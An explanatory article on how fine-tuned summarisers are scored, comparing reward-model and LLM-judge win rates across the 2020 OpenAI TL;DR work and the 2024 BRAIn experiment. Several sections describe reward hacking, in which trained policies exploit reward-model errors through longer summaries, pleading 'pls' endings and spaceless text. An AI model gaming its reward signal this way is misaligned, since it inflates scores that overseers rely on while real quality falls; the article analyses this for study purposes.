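# Reward-model win rates and LLM-judge win rates for fine-tuned summarisers: what each measures and why they disagree

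## How a fine-tuned summariser is trained and scored

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on human comparisons. People read two outputs and say which is better, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they tend to choose. Summarisation was one of the first large applications of this method to language. The training usually relies on a reward model (RM), a second neural network that takes a text and a summary of it and returns a score, because people could not grade every summary the model produces during training. The whole procedure is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

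Having people check whether training improved the summaries is slow and expensive, so papers often report one or both of two automatic figures. The reward-model win rate is the share of test posts on which a reward model scores the new summary above a comparison summary. The LLM-judge win rate is the share on which a general language model, prompted to compare the two, picks the new one. The two rates can differ widely for the same set of summaries, and sometimes they rank summarisers differently. Such a gap may reflect a fault in the summariser, a fault in one of the scorers, or no fault at all, depending on how the training went and what each rate measures.

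### From a Reddit post to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern that most later experiments follow. They used the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which has about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow. They also limited summaries to 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because length by itself affects which summary people prefer. This left 123,169 posts, and they held out about 5% for validation.

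In one of the posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, a trip to the beach the next day with a girl he met at a festival. He had a girlfriend for three years but never went on an actual date. His own summary, which serves as the reference summary, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". A reader who saw only that line would probably think he had recently left a long relationship. The reference summary that a trained model has to beat can therefore be fairly weak.

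The researchers first fine-tune a pretrained model to predict the reference summaries, which produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Their 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model summarised the beach post as a question about what to bring and do on a date with a girl the poster had met a few days earlier. The summary is accurate but omits that this is his first date.

The researchers next collected preference pairs. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, the reference summary and the current policy (the summariser being trained, treated as a probability distribution over summaries of a given post). Hired labellers compared two summaries at a time and chose the one that better conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the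 researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful human judges disagreed about a quarter of the time.

The RM learns from these pairs. Stiennon and colleagues started from the SFT model and added an output layer that returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, for post $x$ and summary $y$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

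$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of 0 means an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, a lead of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. Only differences enter the loss, so adding the same amount to every score on a given post changes nothing. A raw score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning until one compares it with the score of another summary of the same post, or fixes a zero by convention. (Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.)

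Most labels record only which output the annotator preferred. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer it, but Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual practice is to reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of preference in the loss, but the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing gains. So when an RM scores one summary far above another, the gap mostly reflects how consistently people chose that way on similar pairs.

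Preference training proper now adjusts the policy $\pi$ to earn a high score without straying far from the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the SFT model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. For a single summary the penalty is $\beta \log\big[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$, so a summary that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model loses about $2.3\beta$ from its reward. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of summary and keeps its output close to the sort of text the RM was trained on, where the RM's scores are most reliable. Stiennon and colleagues optimised the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Afterwards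 the model's summary of the beach post opened "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", and went on to the tips and the nerves.

It is possible to skip the explicit RM. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the penalised objective, in which the best policy is the SFT model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned round, that equation expresses the reward as $\beta \log\big[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big]$ plus a term that depends only on the post, and this term cancels as soon as one subtracts the scores of two summaries of the same post. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

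$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

which one can minimise directly on preference pairs, with no reinforcement learning. The policy's own log-ratio does the work of a score.

### Human pairs and machine-labelled pairs

DPO trains on pairs of summaries ranked by people or by an RM. Rafailov and colleagues used the human comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected, on summaries from a different (though similarly trained) SFT model. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed RSO, which draws fresh summaries from an estimate of the best policy and uses an RM to rank them into pairs. In *BRAIn*, Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) compared their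 own method with RSO, with DPO on human pairs, and with DPO-sft, in which an RM labels summaries drawn from the SFT model. They sampled 32 summaries for each post and arranged them in 16 pairs for DPO-sft and RSO.

DPO and DPO-sft use the same loss function but different labels. DPO trains on human-labelled pairs, which contain human noise, while DPO-sft trains on pairs labelled by a reward model (RM), which contain that RM's systematic errors. If the same RM later scores the test summaries, it rewards the policy for having learned those errors. A "training RM" is any reward model whose scores or labels shaped the policy. A policy trained on human pairs with plain DPO has no training RM in the strict sense. Scoring it alongside RM-trained policies with their training RM is therefore not a like-for-like comparison, because only those policies learned from that RM.

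### What a win rate counts

For a scorer $S$ and $n$ test posts, the win rate of a policy against the reference summaries is

$$W_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,S \text{ prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the policy's summary of post $i$ and the bracket counts 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. When $S$ is an RM, "prefers" means $r(x_i,y_i) > r(x_i,y_i^{\mathrm{ref}})$. When $S$ is an LLM judge, it means that the model, given the post, both summaries and some instructions, returns a verdict for $y_i$. (Some prompts also allow a tie, which a paper then has to count somehow.)

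Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define win rate more generally, using four ingredients: a distribution of posts, a policy, a distribution of comparison summaries, and a source of preferences. They prove that any evaluation which respects both the preferences and how often each output occurs must be a win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities. This is a good argument for using win rates, but it doesn't help in choosing between an RM and a judge, because the theorem takes the source of preferences as given and the two figures differ only in that source.

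Neither win rate measures how much better one summary is than another. An RM win rate keeps only the sign of the score difference, and a judge's verdict has no margin. Suppose summariser A leads the reference by 0.1 on every post, while summariser B leads by 3 on 60% of posts and trails by 0.2 on the rest. The RM win rate is 100% for A and 60% for B. Even if the RM were a perfect Bradley-Terry model of human readers, those readers would choose A's summaries over the reference about 52% of the time and B's about 75% of the time, which reverses the ranking.

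An RM win rate is therefore a poor forecast of how often people would agree. A policy whose summaries score exactly 1 higher on every post has an RM win rate of 100% but, with the same flawless RM, a human win rate of 73%. This 27-point gap arises without any reward hacking, because the RM win rate counts every likely win as a certain one. Lambert mentions that people commonly run LLM judges at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes the verdicts close to deterministic. A judge run that way also counts weak leanings as full wins, so this effect doesn't predict whether the RM or the judge will give the higher win rate, and the size of the gap between them proves little by itself.

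### How precise the figures are

A win rate is an average of zeros and ones, and its standard error is the one that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for any evaluation of that kind:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 posts and a win rate of 65%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/1000} \approx 0.015$, or 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate, from about 62% to 68%. Pandey and colleagues report intervals of about 1.2 points either side of judge win rates near 60%, which corresponds to about 6,500 posts.

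The standard error of the difference between two summarisers' win rates depends on whether they summarised the same posts. If one wins on 65% of 1,000 posts and the other wins on 62% of a different 1,000, the standard error is about 2.2 points, and the 3-point lead falls short of the usual 5% significance threshold. If both summarised the same posts, one can take the difference post by post, which cancels the variation that comes from some posts being easier for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points and the same lead just passes the threshold. Miller calls this reduction "free", and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison as a general rule. However, papers on summarisers mostly report separate win rates, and readers can't calculate the paired standard error from those alone.

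Even correct-looking error bars may understate the uncertainty. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors from typical LLM evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. If that held for the example above, the true standard error would be between 2.5 and 3.8 points. The formula also accounts only for random variation in which posts were selected for the test set. If a scorer systematically favours an irrelevant feature, adding posts will narrow the interval around the wrong value without correcting the bias.

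### What question each figure answers

Pandey and colleagues describe the training-RM win rate as capturing how effectively a method maximises the specified reward, which seems right. This makes it useful for comparing training algorithms. It is weaker evidence of summary quality, because an RM's score is part quality and part error, and a higher score doesn't show which part rose. Past some point, summaries can even get worse as the score rises, which is called overoptimisation.

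The judge win rate instead measures whether the policy also improves according to a scorer it was not trained against. A high judge win rate does not rule out reward hacking, meaning gains in score that come from exploiting the RM's errors, because the judge and the RM may share those errors. If both favour longer summaries, for example, a policy can raise both win rates by writing longer summaries. Pandey and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that a high judge win rate "ensures that the alignment method is not resorting to reward-hacking".

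Stiennon and colleagues measured human preference directly, which neither win rate does, by asking people to choose between the policy's summaries and the reference summaries. People chose the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on preferences 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, however, and controlling for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points.

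### Reward models as metrics

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the RM, a training component, and the judge, a measuring instrument, are the same kind of thing, studied by two communities that rarely read each other's work. Both take generated text as input and return a rating of its quality, and both aim to match human judgement. They also share failures, such as a preference for long answers or a confident tone. Lambert's textbook likewise treats LLM-as-a-judge as "generative reward modeling" and notes that many people now use judges in place of RMs to create preference data.

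Gehrmann supports the claim that the two fields are separate with a citation count. Across up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work in their own field. Two small experiments are meant to show the harm this separation does. On a reward-model benchmark for translation, CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o by 86% to 80% from English into Chinese. But it lost by 12 points from German into English and by 18 from Chinese into English, so the experiment is weaker support than the first result alone suggests. In the other experiment, Gehrmann prompted several language models to say whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using 7,793 human-rated examples from the SEAHORSE benchmark. None of them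 matched an older model fine-tuned for that task.

Gehrmann advises against using the same scorer for training and evaluation, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, even if a training RM and a judge are the same kind of object, they differ in how they were used, because the policy was trained to produce summaries that the RM rates highly and was never optimised against the judge. An LLM judge that supplied the training labels would be in the same position as the training RM, and an RM that played no part in training or model selection could serve as a judge.

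Using different models for training and scoring may still not be enough. In the SEAHORSE experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies, gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries, whereas the human raters had agreed on 73%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models respond to similar features of the text. If those features are misleading, the second model would repeat the first one's mistake.

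## OpenAI's 2020 test of a reward model against human readers

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so their judgments need to be checked against people's. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with increasing optimisation against one RM, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The work predates LLM judges, so it has no judge win rate, but it directly measures human preference at each strength of training, which is more useful and can be compared with the RM's prediction.

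### Rising scores and falling preference

The RM in this test was an early version with 1.3 billion parameters. The comparisons listed in the paper's appendix add up to about 47,000 labels for this RM and nearly 65,000 for the final RMs. To get policies at different distances from the SFT model, the team varied $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty. One policy trained against this RM ended at a KL divergence of 3.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) with $\beta = 0.10$. The divergence was 9.4 with $\beta = 0.07$ and 19 with $\beta = 0.05$. The over-trained policy whose samples the team published had reached 250.

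If a summary has about 50 tokens, a divergence of 250 nats is 5 nats per token. On a geometric average, the policy then gives each token it writes roughly 150 times the probability that the SFT model would. At 19 nats, the factor is about 1.5.

After light training, labellers chose the policy's summaries more often than before. With further training, human preference fell behind the reward model's prediction and then dropped, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, meaning that higher-scored summaries tended to be less popular.

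In its blog post on the project, OpenAI reported that the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Almost no human-written summary scores higher than that, so beyond this point the RM had little human writing to go by. (The figure comes from one RM on one dataset, and there's no particular reason to expect the same percentile elsewhere.)

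The over-trained policy wrote strange summaries. In one post, an athletic 28-year-old asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???", although the man hadn't mentioned logistics and wasn't stubbornly postponing anything. Stiennon and colleagues published eight of these samples, on subjects that include a broken fridge and old scars. All eight contain a triple question mark, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and a "pls" near the end. The team pointed out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but the policy had more or less collapsed onto a single template, which the KL penalty is partly there to prevent.

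ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap with the reference summary, breaks down in the same way as learned RMs. The team tested both with best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. They tried values of $N$ up to 2,048. With ROUGE as the score, human preference peaked at a smaller $N$ than with any of the RMs, and at a much lower level.

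The best-of-$N$ results also suggest that KL divergence from the SFT model is not a universal measure of the risk of over-optimisation. For best-of-$N$, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or only about 6.6 nats at $N = 2{,}048$. The PPO policies had moved further from the SFT model, yet labellers found PPO and best-of-$N$ summaries about equally good at the same average reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model in place of human readers and also concluded that KL is not a reliable way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

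### What the reward model had learned

These were good reward models by the usual standards. Most of the published checks were on the final two, which had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, about as often as an individual labeller did. A panel of three or more labellers agreed with them 84% of the time.

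The larger RM also did well on CNN/DM, a dataset of news articles, although all its preference labels came from Reddit posts. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (66.9%). This result is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that always picks the longer summary agreed with labellers on 62.4% of the same kind of pairs, three quarters of the way from chance (50%) to the RM's rate.

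Length was the RM's best-documented weakness. The team had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked how often the RM preferred the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger RM preferred it 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. (The appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2% for what looks like the same test.) When the edit made the summary longer, the RM preferred it 89.2% of the time and the people 88.6%. So people also favoured longer summaries, but the RM favoured them more strongly.

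A policy trained on such a score can raise it by writing longer summaries. OpenAI reported that its policies converged to the longest summaries the task allowed. When the team controlled for length, the policies lost 5 points, less than half of the measured gain.

Another check may help explain the pleading. The team added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from r/tifu, a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't usually want advice. The smaller RM preferred the original summary to the one with the irrelevant question only 34.3% of the time. About two thirds of the TL;DR posts concern relationships, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary, so an RM could easily learn from them to favour closing questions. The "pls" at the end of the over-trained summaries looks like a more extreme form of the same error. This is a guess, because the r/tifu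 check used a later RM than the one behind those summaries, though the two were the same size.

Making the RM bigger removed some errors and added others. The larger RM chose the original r/tifu summary 74.5% of the time. But given a post's title and the same title written twice, it chose the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller RM. Average accuracy rose slowly with scale, by about 1.8% for each doubling of model size and 1.1% for each doubling of the data, but it doesn't show which errors a policy could still exploit.

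### Agreement before and after training

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often two scorers agreed when comparing two summaries from the same model. They did this first for the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and then for the policy they had trained from it. The ranges are standard errors.

| Scorers | Supervised model's summaries | Trained policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and labeller | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
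| 6.7B RM and labeller | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B RM and labeller | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| 6.7B RM and 1.3B RM | 78.8% ± 1.0 | 71.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE and labeller | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |

In the second row, the 6.7B RM, which was used to train this policy, lost 7 points of agreement with labellers on the policy's output. The 1.3B RM, which played no part in the training, lost 10. If the policy had mainly been exploiting mistakes peculiar to the 6.7B RM, that RM should have lost more than the 1.3B RM. A likelier explanation is that the trained policy's summaries of a given post are closer in quality, which makes them harder to choose between. Labellers also agreed less with one another on these summaries. Their figure is very imprecise, but the researchers saw a similar pattern when they compared summaries themselves. They agreed about 65% of the time on pairs from a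 single trained policy and about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs.

The table also doesn't rule out that the policy was exploiting the RM, because an error that the policy exploits in every summary cancels out when both summaries in a pair come from that policy. For example, if the RM overrates pleas for help and both summaries end in one, the pleas don't affect which summary it prefers. They would affect a comparison with the reference summary, which is what a win rate is based on. An RM can therefore agree with people about which of a policy's summaries is better and still be badly wrong about how good they all are.

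(The two RMs agree with each other more than either agrees with a labeller. They learned from the same labels, so some of this may be shared error, but some of it is just that neither has an individual labeller's inconsistency.)

### Why selection inflates the score

Selecting on any noisy measurement produces some gap between score and preference, even if the reward model has no quirk as odd as favouring summaries that plead. The numbers that follow are illustrative and don't come from the 2020 experiment.

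Suppose the RM's score for a summary is the sum of its true quality and an error:

$$s = q + e$$

Suppose a summary's quality $q$ and the reward model's error $e$ in scoring it are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model then picks the better of two random summaries 75% of the time.

Now draw 16 summaries and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, and the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's expected score is

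$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{best}}] \approx 1.77 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.5$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each supplies half of the winner's lead:

$$\mathbb{E}[q_{\text{best}}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{best}}] \approx 1.25$$

The RM overstates the gain by a factor of two. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the RM's estimated lead of 2.5 over an average summary means a 92% chance that a reader prefers the winner, while the true lead of 1.25 means 78%. The RM's errors still average zero over all 16 summaries, but the winner's error tends to be positive because an error in a summary's favour helps it win. PPO doesn't explicitly pick the best of 16 summaries, but it makes high-scoring summaries more probable, so it selects for error along with quality.

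Selection also makes the RM less accurate at comparing the summaries it selects. Given the winners from two separate batches of 16, the RM picks the better one about 66% of the time, down from 75% without selection, because the winners' scores are closer together but the errors in them remain. The same effect may account for some of the fall in the table above.

This illustration can't reproduce the second half of the 2020 curve, where people liked the summaries less and less. With independent normal errors, more selection always raises expected quality a little. The best of 1,000 summaries has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected quality of about 2.3. For quality to stop rising, some errors have to be much larger than the normal distribution allows. If one summary in the batch ends in a phrase that earns it 10 extra points, it will win almost regardless of its quality, so the winner's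 expected quality is roughly 0, the average for the batch. For quality to fall below that, the phrase has to make the summary worse. In a summary of about 50 tokens it probably will, because the pleading leaves less room to describe the post.

The early RM's labels may explain why it could make such large errors. Going by the appendix, the most heavily optimised summaries among its 47,000 comparisons came from best-of-63 sampling, 3.2 nats from a supervised model. Only about 2,600 comparisons included a summary from a PPO policy, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats. An error rate measured on text like this is weak evidence of how the RM will behave at 250 nats.

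### Why new posts don't solve the problem

Stiennon and colleagues say the over-trained policy "overfits" the reward model (RM). This common term wrongly suggests that a held-out test set would expose the problem, as it does when a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at what the RM rewards, but that is no longer what people want. *Lecture 9*, published alongside the textbook, states that the RM's scores rise on the validation set too.

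A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model can get a high training-RM win rate even on new posts. Papers normally compute this win rate on posts that the policy never saw in training, which is a fair test of whether it has learned something general. But ending every summary with a plea is a general habit. The same reward model scores the new posts, so the habit works as well on a new post about a fridge as it did on the training posts about landlords.

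The wider pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, and Goodhart's original wording fits this case better than the popular version about measures and targets. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here the pattern is the correlation between RM score and human preference, and the pressure came from PPO. The correlation was real, but the team measured it on summaries that had not yet been optimised very hard.

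Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. This is surely right if it means that every RM has errors that training can find, but it doesn't mean that every trained policy is past its peak. The final 2020 policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats, and people preferred their summaries to the reference ones. Overoptimisation has also appeared in later methods. On the same Reddit data, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that existing DPO-type methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the training data and then got worse as the KL divergence grew, according to a model standing in for human preference. A variant that reweights the training examples avoided the decline, even with a weak KL penalty.

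One fix is to collect new labels on summaries written by the trained policy. The 2020 team added roughly 17,600 comparisons for the final RMs, of which about 12,000 include a summary from a PPO policy trained against an earlier RM. Such labels can train the next RM to give lower scores to summaries that exploit the earlier RM's errors. However, the next RM will have errors of its own, and a policy trained hard enough against it may learn to exploit those instead.

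The other approach is to change the scorer. In the 2020 experiment, OpenAI used its own labellers, who came from the pool of contractors whose choices had trained the RM. Any taste peculiar to that pool, such as a preference for long summaries, would raise the policy's scores from both the RM and the labellers. The experiment measured how far the RM failed to predict these labellers' judgements, and readers in general might have given the policies lower marks.

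Human raters are expensive, so a second model often replaces them. Lambert describes a test by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half and trained one reward model (RM) on each half. They used the first RM to train a policy and the second only to score it. Gains on the first RM carried over to the second up to about 150,000 training samples, but eventually stopped doing so. This kind of split can expose errors an RM learns from quirks in its half of the data. It is much less useful for finding errors that both RMs learn, such as overvaluing length.

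## A large gain by the reward model and none by the judge: the 2024 BRAIn experiment

Pandey and colleagues at IBM Research used two quite different models to score four summarisers against the reference summaries. One was their training RM, and the other was Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model from Mistral AI, which they prompted to act as a judge. The RM scored DPO-sft about 4 points above DPO, while the judge scored them level. Pandey and colleagues called this "indicative of reward-hacking", but the figures are also consistent with a more mundane explanation.

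### Four methods and one reward model

The SFT model and the RM both came from CarperAI, which develops the open-source RLHF library trlX. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* walks through the pipeline, which reconstructs OpenAI's 2020 work using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The RM was trained on 92,858 human comparisons. Some of these compare a model's summary with the reference summary, the kind of pair that a win rate counts. The RM's download page, CarperAI's *openai_summarize_tldr_rm_checkpoint*, has no model card and gives no accuracy, so it is unclear how well the RM learned the human judgments.

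DPO-sft and RSO reduce the RM's scores on each post's 32 sampled summaries to 16 winners and 16 losers. BRAIn, the method Pandey and colleagues were proposing, keeps the scores and handles all 32 together. When the samples come from the SFT model, summary $i$ gets a target weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} e^{r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is its RM score. Training compares this with a second weight, $v_i$, which measures how far the current policy already favours the summary:

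$$v_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} \pi(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_j\mid x)}$$

Each update then raises or lowers the log-probability of summary $i$ in proportion to $w_i - v_i$. At the start the policy is the SFT model, so every $v_i$ is 1/32, and any summary with a target weight above 1/32 becomes more probable. The updates fall to zero once the two sets of weights match. At that point the policy is the SFT model reweighted by $e^{r}$, which is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$.

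Keeping the scores matters most when two summaries score almost the same. BRAIn gives two summaries that score 2 points apart relative weights of 88% and 12%, and gives two that score 0.1 apart weights of 52% and 48%. DPO-sft treats both pairs alike, as one winner and one loser. An RM is more likely to misrank a close pair, so BRAIn relies less on the RM's least reliable rankings.

Pandey and colleagues also tested BRAIn with individual parts of the method disabled. Its RM win rate on TL;DR fell from 95.21% to 61.1% with every $v_i$ set to zero, and to 93.48% without fresh samples from the improving policy. They give no judge win rates for these variants.

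The main results on TL;DR, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Source of preference labels | RM win rate (%) | Mixtral win rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | People | 86.72 ± 0.82 | 60.26 ± 1.18 | 26.5 |
| DPO-sft | RM | 90.86 ± 0.70 | 60.55 ± 1.18 | 30.3 |
| RSO | RM | 91.24 ± 0.68 | 60.41 ± 1.18 | 30.8 |
| BRAIn | RM | 95.21 ± 0.52 | 64.74 ± 1.16 | 30.5 |

The dataset's test split has 6,553 posts.

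### Level and ranking

In every row of the table, the RM win rate is 26 to 31 points higher than the judge win rate. This is a gap in level, which is different from a change in ranking, where one scorer puts policy A above policy B and the other puts B above A. A large gap in level doesn't by itself affect the choice between training methods, but a change in ranking would.

Sampling error could explain every change in ranking in the table. RSO scores 0.4 points above DPO-sft under the RM and 0.1 points below it under the judge, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors. BRAIn is clearly first under both scorers. The disagreement to explain is over DPO, which is clearly last under the RM but statistically indistinguishable from DPO-sft and RSO under the judge.

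Agreement on single verdicts is also a poor guide to agreement on rankings. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites 2025 work in which the quality of a judge's individual verdicts did not match the quality of its ranking. A scorer that is often wrong about single posts can still rank systems well if its mistakes affect all the systems equally.

### How much of the gain should a judge see?

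Suppose the judge agrees with the RM's verdict on a fixed share $a$ of posts, whichever way the RM's verdict goes. The judge can then prefer the policy's summary in two ways. Either the RM prefers it and the judge agrees, or the RM prefers the reference summary and the judge disagrees. With $R$ for the RM win rate and $J$ for the judge's,

$$J = aR + (1-a)(1-R)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, with one judge accuracy for cases where the true answer is "yes" and another for cases where it is "no". The paper treats human verdicts as the truth, but the algebra is the same when an RM's verdicts replace them. It shows that an imperfect judge pulls high rates down and low rates up. When both accuracies equal $a$, the judge pulls rates towards 50%.

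DPO's two win rates give $a \approx 0.64$. A judge would have the same $a$ if it copied the RM on 28% of posts and chose at random on the rest. Even if the RM preferred the policy's summary on every post, this judge's win rate for the policy would be only 64%. We should therefore expect a 30-point gap between two scorers that disagree this often, and the gap doesn't show which of them is wrong.

Each extra point of RM win rate adds only 0.28 points to the judge win rate. DPO-sft leads DPO by 4.1 points in RM win rate, so its lead in judge win rate should be about 1.2 points.

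| Method | Predicted judge win rate (%) | Observed (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft | 61.4 | 60.55 | −0.9 |
| RSO | 61.5 | 60.41 | −1.1 |
| BRAIn | 62.6 | 64.74 | +2.1 |

If the judge win rates are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are roughly 0.9 points for DPO-sft and RSO and 1.0 for BRAIn. The flat part of the judge's row is therefore equally compatible with disagreement between the scorers without reward hacking and with no real gain from DPO-sft. On 6,553 posts, the predicted lead of 1.2 points would be 76 extra judge wins, and DPO-sft got 19. An unpaired comparison would need about 28,000 posts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.2-point lead.

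BRAIn does better with the judge than the formula predicts. Estimating $a$ from DPO, DPO-sft and RSO together gives 0.63, which fits all three to within about one standard error. With this value, BRAIn's predicted judge win rate is 61.9%, about four standard errors below the observed figure. BRAIn's lead with the judge must therefore come from more than a higher RM win rate combined with the same amount of disagreement between the RM and the judge.

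### When agreement isn't constant

The formula requires $a$ to stay the same from one policy to the next, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also rebuilt OpenAI's TL;DR pipeline and measured how often their RMs agreed with GPT-3.5 on the same preference pairs. The 6.9-billion-parameter RM agreed 76.7% of the time, the 2.8-billion-parameter RM 72.6%, and the 1-billion-parameter RM only about 40%, which is worse than chance. (The 40% is odd, because the same RM matched human labels on 63% of its validation pairs.) An implied rate of 0.64 for CarperAI's RM and Mixtral is compatible with these results, but they show that $a$ depends on the pair of scorers, and it also depends on the summaries.

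The scorers probably agree more often on easy pairs. Huang and colleagues found that their RMs were more accurate when the two scores were further apart, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2026 result by Brocai and Becker that disagreement between judges concentrates on pairs of similar quality. A policy that really improves should beat the reference summaries by wider margins, which should increase agreement between the scorers. This may be why BRAIn does better than the formula predicts. It also makes the formula slightly too lenient a test of DPO-sft, because a real improvement should have produced a gain of somewhat more than 1.2 points.

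Reward hacking pushes $a$ the other way, and Huang and colleagues recorded an extreme case. Two of their 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned more reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries were missing spaces between words, and one ended "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated", which resembles the pleading in OpenAI's over-trained samples from 2020. Constant agreement above 50% cannot produce this result, because the formula then keeps the judge win rate above 50% whenever the RM win rate is. DPO-sft shows no such collapse, so if it was exploiting the RM, it did so mildly enough for some real gain to cancel the damage.

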